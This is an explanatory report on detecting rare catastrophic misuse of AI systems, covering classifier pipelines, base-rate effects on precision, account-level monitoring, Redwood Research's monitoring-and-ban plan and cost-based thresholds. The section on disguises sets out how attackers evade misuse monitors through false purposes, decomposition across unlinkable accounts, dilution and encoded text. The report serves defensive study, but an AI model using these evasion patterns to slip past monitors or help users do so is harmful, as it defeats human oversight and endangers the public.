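# Detecting rare catastrophic misuse of AI systems when harmful requests imitate benign ones

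## What a misuse detector does and how misuse is disguised

A misuse detector is a program that monitors how people use an AI system and identifies those who want its help to do harm. These systems are large language models, which answer questions, write text and software, and work as "agents" that carry out long tasks using other software tools. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as the use of one or more models to advance an illegal or unethical task. Much misuse is everyday abuse such as spam and fraud. A very small part could end in catastrophe, especially help with biological or chemical weapons or with large cyberattacks, and developers have built special detectors for that part.

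Concern about misuse has grown as models have become more capable. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5, one of the company's Claude models, could give a malicious actor in biology significant uplift, meaning help that the actor could not get elsewhere. Such actors are very few among millions of users, and the capable ones try to look like ordinary users. The standard tool against them is the misuse classifier, a model that scores a request, a reply or a longer record of use for prohibited harm. It is usually smaller than the model it guards.

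### The path of a request

When a user asks a chatbot for help with an experiment on a virus, the first barrier to misuse is the chatbot's own training. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it trains its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests and to answer borderline questions in virology or genetic engineering with general insight but no actionable steps. How well this works varies from model to model. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger lies in the context and the user makes no explicitly harmful request.

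Skilled prompting can get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse (a "jailbreak"), so developers add separate classifiers as a safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that Anthropic later deployed. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the reply as the model generates it. After every token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimates how likely the finished reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a set level. The classifier has to predict harm before the reply is finished because users see the text as it is generated, and text they have already seen can't be withdrawn.

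What the user notices depends on the product. On Fable 5, Anthropic reroutes a flagged request to Opus 5, a capable model that is weaker in biology, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes a milder measure, in which the system adds instructions to the model's system prompt to steer the reply away from, for example, working malware. OpenAI blocks replies that its filters flag as unsafe, and each block triggers an automated review, which passes to a person when needed.

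Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the slower review that follows. Offline monitors examine records after the event. They are more accurate than live classifiers because they don't face the same limits on time and computing, but they can't intervene at the moment of harm. Their results show how often people get past the live classifiers, what methods they use, and how often those classifiers block legitimate work. As a last step, Anthropic and OpenAI suspend or close accounts for serious violations, and OpenAI may notify the police in egregious cases.

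Anthropic exempts organisations it has vetted from certain classifier actions but continues to monitor them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme, announced in September 2026, in which automated flags go straight to the customer's own staff and no Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations. All these accounts come from the companies, and both OpenAI and Sharma et al. acknowledge withholding details for security.

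### Dual use, and who counts as malicious

To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic gives this example along with captopril, a blood pressure drug that began with scientists isolating toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine laboratory and someone planning an attack may therefore use identical words to ask about growing a virus. Such a request is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and its text does not show which one the writer intends.

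Dual use makes it hard to say when a detector has erred. Anthropic's biology classifier is designed to flag dual-use content as well as plainly harmful content, plus a safety margin of questions that are very probably innocent. The company defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope. An honest virologist whose professional question is flagged is therefore not a false positive, because the classifier did what its designers wanted. If cases are counted by person instead of by content, the same virologist is a benign user whom the system stopped. Counting by person is the relevant method for catching attackers, and it treats a case as malicious only if the person behind it means harm.

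Researchers cannot check strangers' intentions, so they decide for themselves which cases in their test sets count as malicious. Brown and colleagues labelled a prompt unsafe if it derived from a question that leading models refuse, and safe if it derived from a published quiz on hazardous topics that the same models almost always answer. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) treated exercises from hacking contests as forbidden and ordinary programming as allowed, though they did not think models should actually refuse such exercises. Both choices are sensible for an experiment, but they mean that a published detection rate measures how well a detector recovers the researchers' labels, which may be easier or harder than recognising an attacker.

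### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector normally outputs a score. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors that rate suspicion from 1 to 10. They averaged several ratings of the same material. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores at or above it.

Suppose that 1,000 conversations pass through a detector and that 10 of them are malicious. The base rate, the malicious share of all cases, is 1%. At some threshold the invented results might look like this:

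| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 cases, 10 of them malicious, and flags 8 of the malicious cases and 20 of the benign ones. Recall is the share of malicious cases that it flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, 20 of 990 or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious, 8 of 28 or about 29%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly, here 97.8%. Accuracy is misleading when malicious cases are this rare, because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

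Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also produces more false flags. It might catch a ninth attacker and raise the number of false flags from 20 to 99, for a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 10% and a precision of about 8%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed attacker does compared with a false flag, so statistics alone can't determine the choice.

Researchers therefore often show all thresholds at once with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious case higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The example contains 9,900 pairs of one malicious and one benign conversation, so an AUC of 0.95 would mean that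 the detector ranks 9,405 of them correctly.

The AUC includes performance at thresholds no company could use. Interrupting honest users or sending their conversations to reviewers is expensive, and Pramod and colleagues assume that an operator has a fixed limit on such mistakes. They therefore also report recall with the false positive rate capped at 10%. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, allow a defender to block at most 1% of benign requests that resemble pieces of an attack and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. A recall figure means little unless the reader knows which kind of cap was used.

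A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. Recall and the false positive rate are each computed within one class, malicious or benign, so the ROC curve doesn't change when attacks become rarer. Precision depends on both classes and falls with the base rate, so false alarms can outnumber real detections when misuse is rare. For this reason, Brown and colleagues drew precision–recall curves at several ratios of malicious to benign prompts. Pramod and colleagues rejected the F1 score, a popular measure that combines precision and recall into one number, because it also depends on how common attacks are in the test set.

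### Messages, conversations, accounts and groups

These rates are calculated over the units a detector judges, which can be single messages, conversations, accounts over their whole history, or groups of accounts considered together.

Judging messages one at a time is fast and needs no memory, but it misses misuse that shows only when messages are read together. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives an example from Axios: somebody asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and later, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask either question, so the grounds for suspicion appear only when a detector reads both conversations together. To make this wider analysis practical, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then looks for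 account-level patterns in the summaries. To detect misuse spread across several accounts, Brown and colleagues, in their 2026 work on distributed attacks, built a monitor that clusters similar activity from different accounts and sends the suspicious clusters to a language model for judgement.

Examining several interactions together requires the AI company to keep records, which many business customers' contracts forbid. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks may become visible only across several. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 for the same reason.

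An account doesn't always correspond to one person. A business that builds a product on Claude may have many customers behind one account. Anthropic invites such businesses to pass along a scrambled identifier for each end user so that it can pinpoint violations, but they don't have to. One person can also hold several accounts. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish the requests that a service can link from the requests whose answers reach the same person. Linkability is the defender's ability to connect sessions and accounts that belong to one actor, and every detector above the level of the conversation depends on it.

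The unit also changes what an error rate means. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% per message gives a user who sends 200 messages an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if errors are independent. Repetition also helps the defender. If each of 20 harmful requests has an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance of at least one flag is about 88%. Real errors cluster, so both figures are only rough guides. Some studies use different units for detection and false positive rates. In the 2026 experiments of Brown and colleagues, an attack campaign counts as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, whereas the false positive rate is the share of benign conversations that meet a refusal. Comparing such numbers with a per-message figure from another paper can be badly misleading.

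For agents, the timing of a flag also matters. Pramod and colleagues describe a simulated case in which an agent first commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and emails out the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 71 would count towards recall but come too late to prevent the harm. They therefore give credit only if the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of its goal.

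### Four forms of disguise

An attacker who knows a detector is in use can try to make the evidence look ordinary in four general ways.

One disguise is a false but plausible purpose. Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors exploit dual use to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. In cybersecurity, the false purpose is more often engineering. For example, the coordinating program that Brown and colleagues built for their 2026 study describes each job to the agents under it as routine software work. Such a request may contain nothing odd, since honest people send requests just like it.

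Decomposition means splitting a harmful project into parts that each look benign. Under the formal condition given by Pramod and colleagues, the sub-requests together suffice for the harmful goal, but no single one does. Unlike a multi-turn jailbreak, in which the model eventually gives a prohibited answer, decomposition may never elicit one. The harm arises when the attacker combines the answers, possibly on a computer the defender never sees.

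In dilution, the attacker mixes harmful requests into a large volume of ordinary ones. Brown and colleagues found that precision falls as the benign share of a user's history grows, and a detector that reads only the most recent part of that history may not read the harmful requests at all. Pramod and colleagues similarly made a harder version of their own test by inserting a benign request, with probability one half, into each gap between consecutive harmful steps.

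In the last form of disguise, attackers hide their identity. An attacker may pose as a trustworthy user. Anthropic reports misuse involving business customers' stolen credentials and says such cases are hard to spot without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. An attacker may also spread the work over several accounts that the service cannot connect, so that no single account looks suspicious.

These disguises are easy to combine. The attack in the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues uses a false purpose, decomposition and separate accounts together. A false purpose can defeat a detector however much text it reads, because a consistent liar stays consistent across messages. Decomposition is much less effective once a detector can read all the parts together, which attackers prevent by spreading the parts across separate accounts.

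Another family of attacks garbles or encodes text to hide the meaning of a request from the classifier. Hardly any honest user would write such text, so a defender can block it by its form without understanding the content. Sharma and colleagues did this by training their input classifier to stop attempts to set up coded communication, or to obscure a reply so that nobody could understand it without seeing the request. Such blocking affects few legitimate users, whereas a defender who blocked text that looks like vaccine research would also stop vaccine researchers.

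In 2025, Brown and colleagues measured a related difference between decomposed requests and jailbreaks, a wider class than garbled text. They made a two-dimensional map of a language model's internal activations as it processed prompts of each kind. The jailbreaks lay near harmful questions that models refuse, while the decomposed requests mostly lay near questions that models answer. Such maps can distort distances, but the detection scores also suggest that decomposed requests are harder to distinguish from safe prompts. Llama Guard 3, Meta's off-the-shelf safety classifier, separated unsafe from safe prompts with an AUC of 0.71 for jailbreaks and 0.60 for decomposed requests, where 0.5 is chance.

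## Why rare misuse is buried under false alarms

Honest users send almost all the traffic to an AI service, so even when a detector has high recall and a low false positive rate, nearly all of its flags can be false alarms. Attackers make this worse by disguising harmful requests as benign ones, but the problem would exist even if they didn't.

### How the base rate sets precision

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Of N cases, Nb are malicious, and the detector flags Nbr of them. The other N(1 − b) are benign, and it flags N(1 − b)f of those. Precision is the malicious share of all the flags, and N cancels out:

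precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' rule applied to detection. The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that a flagged case is malicious = b/(1 − b) × r/f

The first factor, the odds of misuse before a flag, depends only on the traffic, and the second, r/f, depends only on the detector. With a recall (r) of 90% and a false positive rate (f) of 0.05%, a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 1,800. If the odds start at one in ten million, a flag raises them to about one in 5,600.

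People who judge such cases by intuition tend to ignore b, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) introduced the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which is about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

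Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Only 2 in every 100,000 records would then be evidence of an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be genuine. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that figure would fall to 58%. If it caught every intrusion but had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the figure would be only about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

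He also considered the person who answers the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most people have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Nobody had run such experiments with security staff, and he acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption. In published test results, several systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting it, and he did not claim that the goal was out of reach.

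A less familiar point in his analysis is that when attacks are very rare, almost every unflagged case is benign, however poor the detector. If one exchange in ten million is catastrophic misuse, then even with a detector that never flags anything, 99.99999% of unflagged exchanges are harmless. A company that samples its unflagged traffic and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned very little about its detector's recall.

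### One dangerous exchange in ten million

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and one of them is catastrophic misuse. With the 90% recall and 0.05% false positive rate used above, the detector flags an average of 0.9 dangerous exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones a day, so its precision is just under 0.02%. For half its flags to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in 100 million, or less than one false flag a day.

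Now suppose that the same detector looks for ordinary abuse, which makes up 1% of the traffic. It flags 90,000 abusive exchanges and 4,950 harmless ones, for a precision of about 95%. The detector hasn't changed, so the higher precision comes entirely from the change in traffic. Some estimates of everyday misuse are higher. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, puts it at roughly 8% of real queries, though it presents this figure as a rough proxy. At that rate the precision would exceed 99%. A company's success against spam or fraud is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of detector can find a bioterrorist.

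Test sets usually contain many attacks, so they can mislead for the same reason. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined a neighbouring problem, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that somebody else's agent reads. Across the eleven evaluations it audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that mixed them with benign cases, and no evaluation varied the share. One of the paper's own detectors had a respectable-looking AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Even that 2% is 200,000 times the base rate in the illustration. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of hidden manipulative intentions and found that GPT-4.1's precision collapsed when only 5% of cases involved such intentions.

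Abbasi and colleagues also varied the mix of benign sessions while holding the attack rate at 2%. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the benign sessions were hard cases. The false positive rate therefore depends on both the detector and the population. A biology classifier tested mostly on cooking questions and homework would show a much lower rate than it would on a service popular with virologists.

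Attackers can lower a detector's recall by disguising their requests. Suppose they learn to look more like ordinary researchers and recall falls from 90% to 30% at the same threshold. The detector now misses seven attacks in ten instead of one. Reviewers can't tell this from their workload, because the number of false alarms doesn't change. Precision drops to about a third of its former value, but it was already so low that nobody would notice.

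The operator can recover recall by lowering the threshold, but this adds false alarms, and how many depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes the simplest case, in which benign and malicious scores follow bell curves of equal width and disguise moves the malicious curve closer to the benign one.

| Situation | Recall | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
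| No disguise | 90% | 0.05% | 5,000 | 0.018% |
| Disguise, same threshold | 30% | 0.05% | 5,000 | 0.006% |
| Disguise, lower threshold | 60% | 0.6% | 60,000 | 0.001% |
| Disguise, lowest threshold | 90% | 6.9% | 690,000 | 0.0001% |

Lowering the threshold to restore 90% detection multiplies the false alarms by almost 140, and the second half of the recovery adds far more of them than the first. Even if abuse made up 1% of traffic, precision at the lowest threshold would be only about 12%. The exact figures mean little because real scores need not follow bell curves. Under these assumptions, though, the disguise lowers the AUC only from 0.999 to about 0.97, and most researchers would call both values excellent.

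### Judging accounts instead of exchanges

An attacker who needs a lot of help gives the detector many chances to catch them, which suggests collecting evidence about a user before acting on it. Research on computer break-ins reached a similar idea long ago. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argued that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposed "waiting-time policies" for responding to them.

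In a second invented example, one user in a million is an attacker who needs 50 exchanges and disguises them so well that the classifier has only a 5% chance of flagging each exchange. Honest users also make 50 exchanges, each with a 0.05% chance of a false flag. If all errors are independent, the binomial distribution gives the results for a rule that reports a user after one, two or three flags.

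| Flags needed to report a user | Attackers caught | Honest users reported, per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 24,700 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 72% | 300 | 0.24% |
| 3 | 46% | 2.4 | 16% |

A single flag gives almost no grounds for suspicion, since about one honest user in forty will have one. But each flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 100, so three flags multiply them by a million, before accounting for the 47 exchanges that drew no flag. A reviewer could reasonably read every account that the three-flag rule reports, but the rule misses more than half the attackers.

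These results depend heavily on the classifier's errors being independent, but in practice neither false alarms nor misses are. Suppose one honest user in 10,000 works in a field such as virology, where the classifier flags 5% of exchanges. The overall false positive rate rises only from 0.05% to 0.0505%, but the three-flag rule now reports another 46 honest specialists per million users, and its precision falls from 16% to about 1%.

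The classifier's misses also cluster by attacker. Suppose one attacker in ten uses a disguise that the classifier flags half the time, while the other nine use disguises that it never flags. The average detection rate is still 5% per exchange, but all three rules now catch only one attacker in ten. A careful imitator tries to find a disguise that is never flagged. If the classifier cannot detect the disguise in the first request, it will probably miss it in the fiftieth. Experiments on user histories have measured how much of the theoretical gain remains in practice.

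### Redwood Research's case for monitoring and bans

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that a company can manage catastrophic misuse even if skilled attackers can jailbreak every individual model, provided they cannot do so many times without being caught. Redwood wrote it when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current and attackers could jailbreak both.

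For biology, the plan begins by removing virology and synthetic biology from the training data of the general model. Customers who need that knowledge use a separate service, which costs more and requires proof of identity such as a passport. Several different AI monitors check its traffic. Some might see only the question or only the answer, and others might see a randomly altered version. These differences make it harder to find one attack that fools them all. Human experts then read the most suspicious queries. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the company bans the user permanently and refers the case to the FBI. An attempted jailbreak also leads to a permanent ban, so attackers can't practise on the live system.

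Redwood Research supposes that experts can read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, that an attack needs 100 queries, and that the monitors have a 5% chance of picking out each harmful one. The chance that all 100 escape detection is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%, so the AI company would catch 99.4% of attackers before they finished.

The base-rate problem remains. At the same 0.1% false positive rate, an honest user who sends 100 queries has nearly a 10% chance of having at least one read. Under the plan, a flag leads to human review and not directly to a ban, so low precision wastes staff time instead of getting innocent customers banned. The separate service also reduces the number of queries to review. If it receives 100,000 biology queries a day, an expert has to read 100 of them, which is about one day's work at five minutes each. A service with 10 million queries a day would need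 about a hundred people.

The 99.4% chance of catching an attacker holds only if experts recognise every harmful query they see. It falls to 92% if they recognise half, and to 63% if they recognise one in five. Such failures are likely with dual-use requests, because the expert often reads the same ambiguous words as the monitor. Experts may also miss harmful queries out of boredom. If one biology query in a million is harmful, an expert who reads 100 flagged queries a day would see a harmful one about once every 200 days. That is a far smaller share of real alarms than the one at which Axelsson expected operators to stop paying attention.

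Review delays also matter. If an attacker can send the last 50 queries before the review finishes, only the first 50 count and the figure is again 92%. Redwood Research suggests pausing users who have many queries awaiting review. The identity checks also have to work, because an attacker with other new accounts ready loses little when the company bans one.

The number of attackers also matters. If 200 people tried independently, each with a 0.6% chance of escape, there would be a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Redwood therefore proposes a limit on the number of cases. A company with more than three open FBI investigations into attempts that used its models would have to close the service or make its monitoring substantially more reliable. This works if the company catches nearly everyone, since four investigations would then mean about four attackers. The rule is least trustworthy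 when monitoring is weakest. If clustered errors mean that the company catches only one in ten, the same four investigations would mean about 40 attackers, 36 of them still at large.

### Why Redwood treats cyberattacks differently

Redwood Research expects AI to add to cybercrime mainly by making hacking cheaper, since thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay. A few hundred harmful queries could be intolerable in biology, but Redwood suggests that keeping harmful cyber queries below 100,000 might be enough to hold the damage under $100 million. Monitors can therefore miss many more harmful queries in cyber than in biology.

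However, a company cannot easily put hacking knowledge in a separate service, because a model that writes good software will probably be capable of cybercrime. Redwood proposes that cheap monitors check all traffic to the main model, stronger monitors check suspicious cases and a random sample, and experts read perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. It accepts that identity checks may be impractical for the main model, which would weaken bans. In that case, the company would estimate the total volume of criminal use and bring in stricter measures if the likely damage grew too large.

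Monitoring is well suited to misuse spread across many queries. Even if experts identified only 1% of 100,000 harmful queries, they would have 1,000 examples to estimate the scale of misuse from. But the figures imply an average of about $1,000 of damage per query, and Redwood limits the argument to models that are not massively superhuman at hacking. An agent that works for hours on one instruction can do far more damage than a model that answers one question. A single large attack by such an agent would look more like the biological case, with few chances to intervene and a very low base rate.

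### Is a 5% detection rate attainable?

The plan requires 5% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, which its critics have sometimes misdescribed as "5% precision". If one query in a million is harmful, 5% recall at that false positive rate gives a precision of only 0.005%. For precision to reach 5%, about one biology query in 950 would have to be harmful.

Critics mainly object that the plan still relies on automated monitors, and attacks on such systems often succeed at least half the time in published tests. Those success rates alone don't rule out the plan, because an attack that fools the monitors 95% of the time still meets Redwood's assumption if each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. Redwood's supporters add that the researchers who achieved such results could usually try repeatedly against the defence, which a banned user can't do. An attacker might still practise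 elsewhere, and Redwood Research itself would let its testers build an imitation of the system from openly available models and look for attacks that also work on the real one.

Some detectors fail to meet even the 5% requirement. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that several specialised products detected none of the harmful prompts in some categories, including hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even when the prompts were openly harmful. General-purpose frontier models did better when simply asked to classify the prompts, which supports using strong models as monitors.

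If scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, a detector needs an AUC of about 0.85 to reach 5% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Brown and colleagues reported in 2025 that Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on decomposed requests, which by this rough estimate corresponds to a recall of about 0.3%. Over 100 independent queries, the chance of at least one flag would be 27%, compared with 99.4% at 5% recall. A group of stronger monitors should do better, but 5% recall is still hard to reach when each of the attacker's requests looks safe on its own.

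Redwood proposes testing this with red teams (testers who play the attacker) who have expertise in both biology and language models. The teams would try to complete about 50 varied harmful queries, and the plan would pass if they were very likely to be caught. This is the right kind of test because it measures whole campaigns and so accounts for the clustering of errors. But showing with 95% confidence that the system catches at least 99% of campaigns would take about 300 independent campaigns, all of them caught. A handful of teams can expose a bad system but can't establish a catch rate like 99.4%.

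*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) bases a later version of the argument on the attacker's time instead of the chance of an alarm. A hypothetical company records how long its red team takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The company tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a second team estimates by trying to evade the identity checks. A model then adds the total delay to the time an attacker would need with an unguarded AI, and calculates how many attackers would give up or fail.

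This approach avoids estimating precision at a tiny base rate, but it needs other difficult estimates, including the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, which leaves out the experts who would be best at imitating real scientists. It also treats attempts as independent. To allow for one discovery that helps everybody, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, longer than the month they allow the company for repairs. The simulation keeps the number of attempts constant, though a widely known jailbreak might well attract more people. Clymer and colleagues describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

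Both proposals are weakest when an attacker needs only a little help. Redwood Research acknowledges that 1 to 30 very good answers might be enough, for instance by supplying a crucial idea, but doubts that such use would help much with bioterrorism. At Redwood's 5% detection rate, a company would have a 79% chance of catching the attacker over 30 queries, 40% over ten and 5% for a single query. More capable models could plausibly provide more of the necessary help in each answer. Clymer and colleagues likewise say that their case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause great harm, and they leave open how to handle attacks that unfold faster than a company can respond.

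## How catastrophic misuse differs from frequent abuse

Most abuse that AI companies deal with is scams, spam, bulk fraud and the mass creation of fake accounts. A company sees thousands of these cases, loses little when it misses one, and can improve its detectors as it goes. There are almost no past biological attacks to learn from, and missing a single one could be disastrous. Someone planning such an attack can also wait, while a fraudster has to keep earning. These differences change where a company should set its detection threshold and how it can test whether its detector works.

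### Past cases to learn from

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). It banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

These totals count banned accounts, not harmful people. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for signing up from a country it doesn't serve. One operator can hold many accounts. Anthropic found a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost. The eightfold rise in 2026 could therefore reflect more abuse, better detection or a few very large networks. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that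 such figures may not be comparable between services or periods.

Even so, a company can learn a lot from this much enforcement. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. Each reversed ban is an example of a probable false alarm, but the reversals can't be used to calculate an error rate because users filed only about one appeal for every 29 bans.

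Confirmed examples help most when the same material recurs. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company compares hashes, or digital fingerprints, of uploaded images with those in databases of known child sexual abuse material. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from such matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for material not yet in the databases. OpenAI sent the centre 126,597 reports over the same period, though several reports can concern the same user or image, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

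Nobody has a comparable database of requests that led to a biological catastrophe. Developers do find some attempts at biological misuse, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes it among seven kinds of harm in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But these cases involve only people Anthropic found, so a detector trained on them would learn to recognise attackers who disguise themselves badly. To cover attackers who disguise themselves well, developers have to invent requests, which reflect what they expect an attacker to write.

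### Losses that don't average out

Suppose fraudsters make 500,000 independent attempts a year on a service, the detector misses one in ten, and each miss costs somebody $200. The loss averages $10 million a year and will almost always fall within 1% of that figure. The company can plan for the loss, and a better detector will visibly reduce it.

Now suppose somebody attempts an attack once every ten years, a successful attack would cost $1 billion, and the detector again misses one attempt in ten. The average loss is still $10 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 there is no loss, and in the remaining year the loss is a hundred times the average. No company operates long enough to balance the quiet years against the bad one, and money can't make up for deaths.

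The company also learns very little about its detector from years without a disaster. Even if the detector missed nine attacks in ten, the company would have a 62% chance of avoiding disaster for five years. Its managers could easily mistake that record for proof that the safeguards work.

Catastrophic attackers can also work more slowly than fraudsters, who need many victims to make money. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a dating scam that probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. An operation of that size leaves many conversations and complaints for a company to find. Somebody planning a single attack can spend months learning what honest researchers ask, send only a few requests a week, and practise on openly available models that no company monitors. But they still need just as much help, so the detector gets many chances to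 catch them if the company keeps its records long enough.

### Where costs put the threshold

A company can allow for unequal losses by comparing the expected cost of each decision. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, letting the request through has an expected cost of p × C_M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Flagging is cheaper when

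p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

Elkan (2001) set out the general form of this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He pointed out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate.

Suppose first that a false alarm about fraud costs a company $1 in staff time and annoyance, while a missed fraud costs $200. Stopping a request then saves money on average if its chance of being fraudulent is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. The company should therefore stop requests that have a 2% chance of being fraudulent. On average, stopping 50 such requests would annoy 49 honest customers, at a cost of $49, and prevent one loss of $200.

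Suppose a false alarm costs $10 because it interrupts a researcher's work, and a missed catastrophe costs $1 billion. To minimize expected cost, the system should answer a request only if the classifier's estimated probability of catastrophic misuse is below about one in 100 million.

In practice this means blocking whole topics. Imagine a service that handles 10 million exchanges a day and receives one request that would lead to catastrophe every 1,000 days, or one in 10 billion exchanges. That rate is far below the one in 10 million used earlier to illustrate false alarms, and it puts the average exchange's risk at one hundredth of the threshold. But if one exchange in 1,000 concerns virology and the catastrophic request is among them, the probability of catastrophe within virology is one in 10 million, ten times the threshold.

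To let a virology question through, the company would need evidence that made harm at least ten times less likely. The text of a dual-use request can't provide that evidence, because an attacker can write the same words. The company's best rule is therefore to block virology altogether, roughly as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5. Over the 1,000 days, this would block 10 million exchanges, cost $100 million and avert a $1 billion loss. Evidence from outside the text could reduce that cost. For instance, the company might be able to safely exempt a customer after checking that it is a genuine laboratory.

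The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag, since a milder response makes false alarms easier to tolerate. Redwood Research gives the example of a company that can afford expert audits of only the most suspicious 0.2% of queries. The same company might refuse the most suspicious 2%, or send them to a weaker model.

### What the cost rule leaves out

The $10 in the virology example covers an interruption, but blocking a researcher may also delay a vaccine. Elkan argued that people who assign costs often make mistakes with missed opportunities like this, and recommended counting benefits and losses from one fixed starting point. In his card example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and costs it $20 if the customer is honest. Approving a payment loses the bank the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns it 2% of the amount if the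 customer is honest.

With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it exceeds about 2%. The threshold hardly falls further for larger payments, because the profit from an honest customer grows along with the possible loss. Biology may be similar, since the knowledge that could do the most damage if misused may also be the most valuable to medicine. A rule that assigns a fixed cost of $10 to each false alarm can't represent that.

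The rule also assumes that blocking a request prevents the harm. An attacker may get the same help from another company's model, an openly available model or a textbook. C_M should therefore include only the harm that the block would avert, which makes it a measure of uplift. If nine in ten attackers would succeed anyway, blocking virology requests averts an expected $100 million instead of $1 billion.

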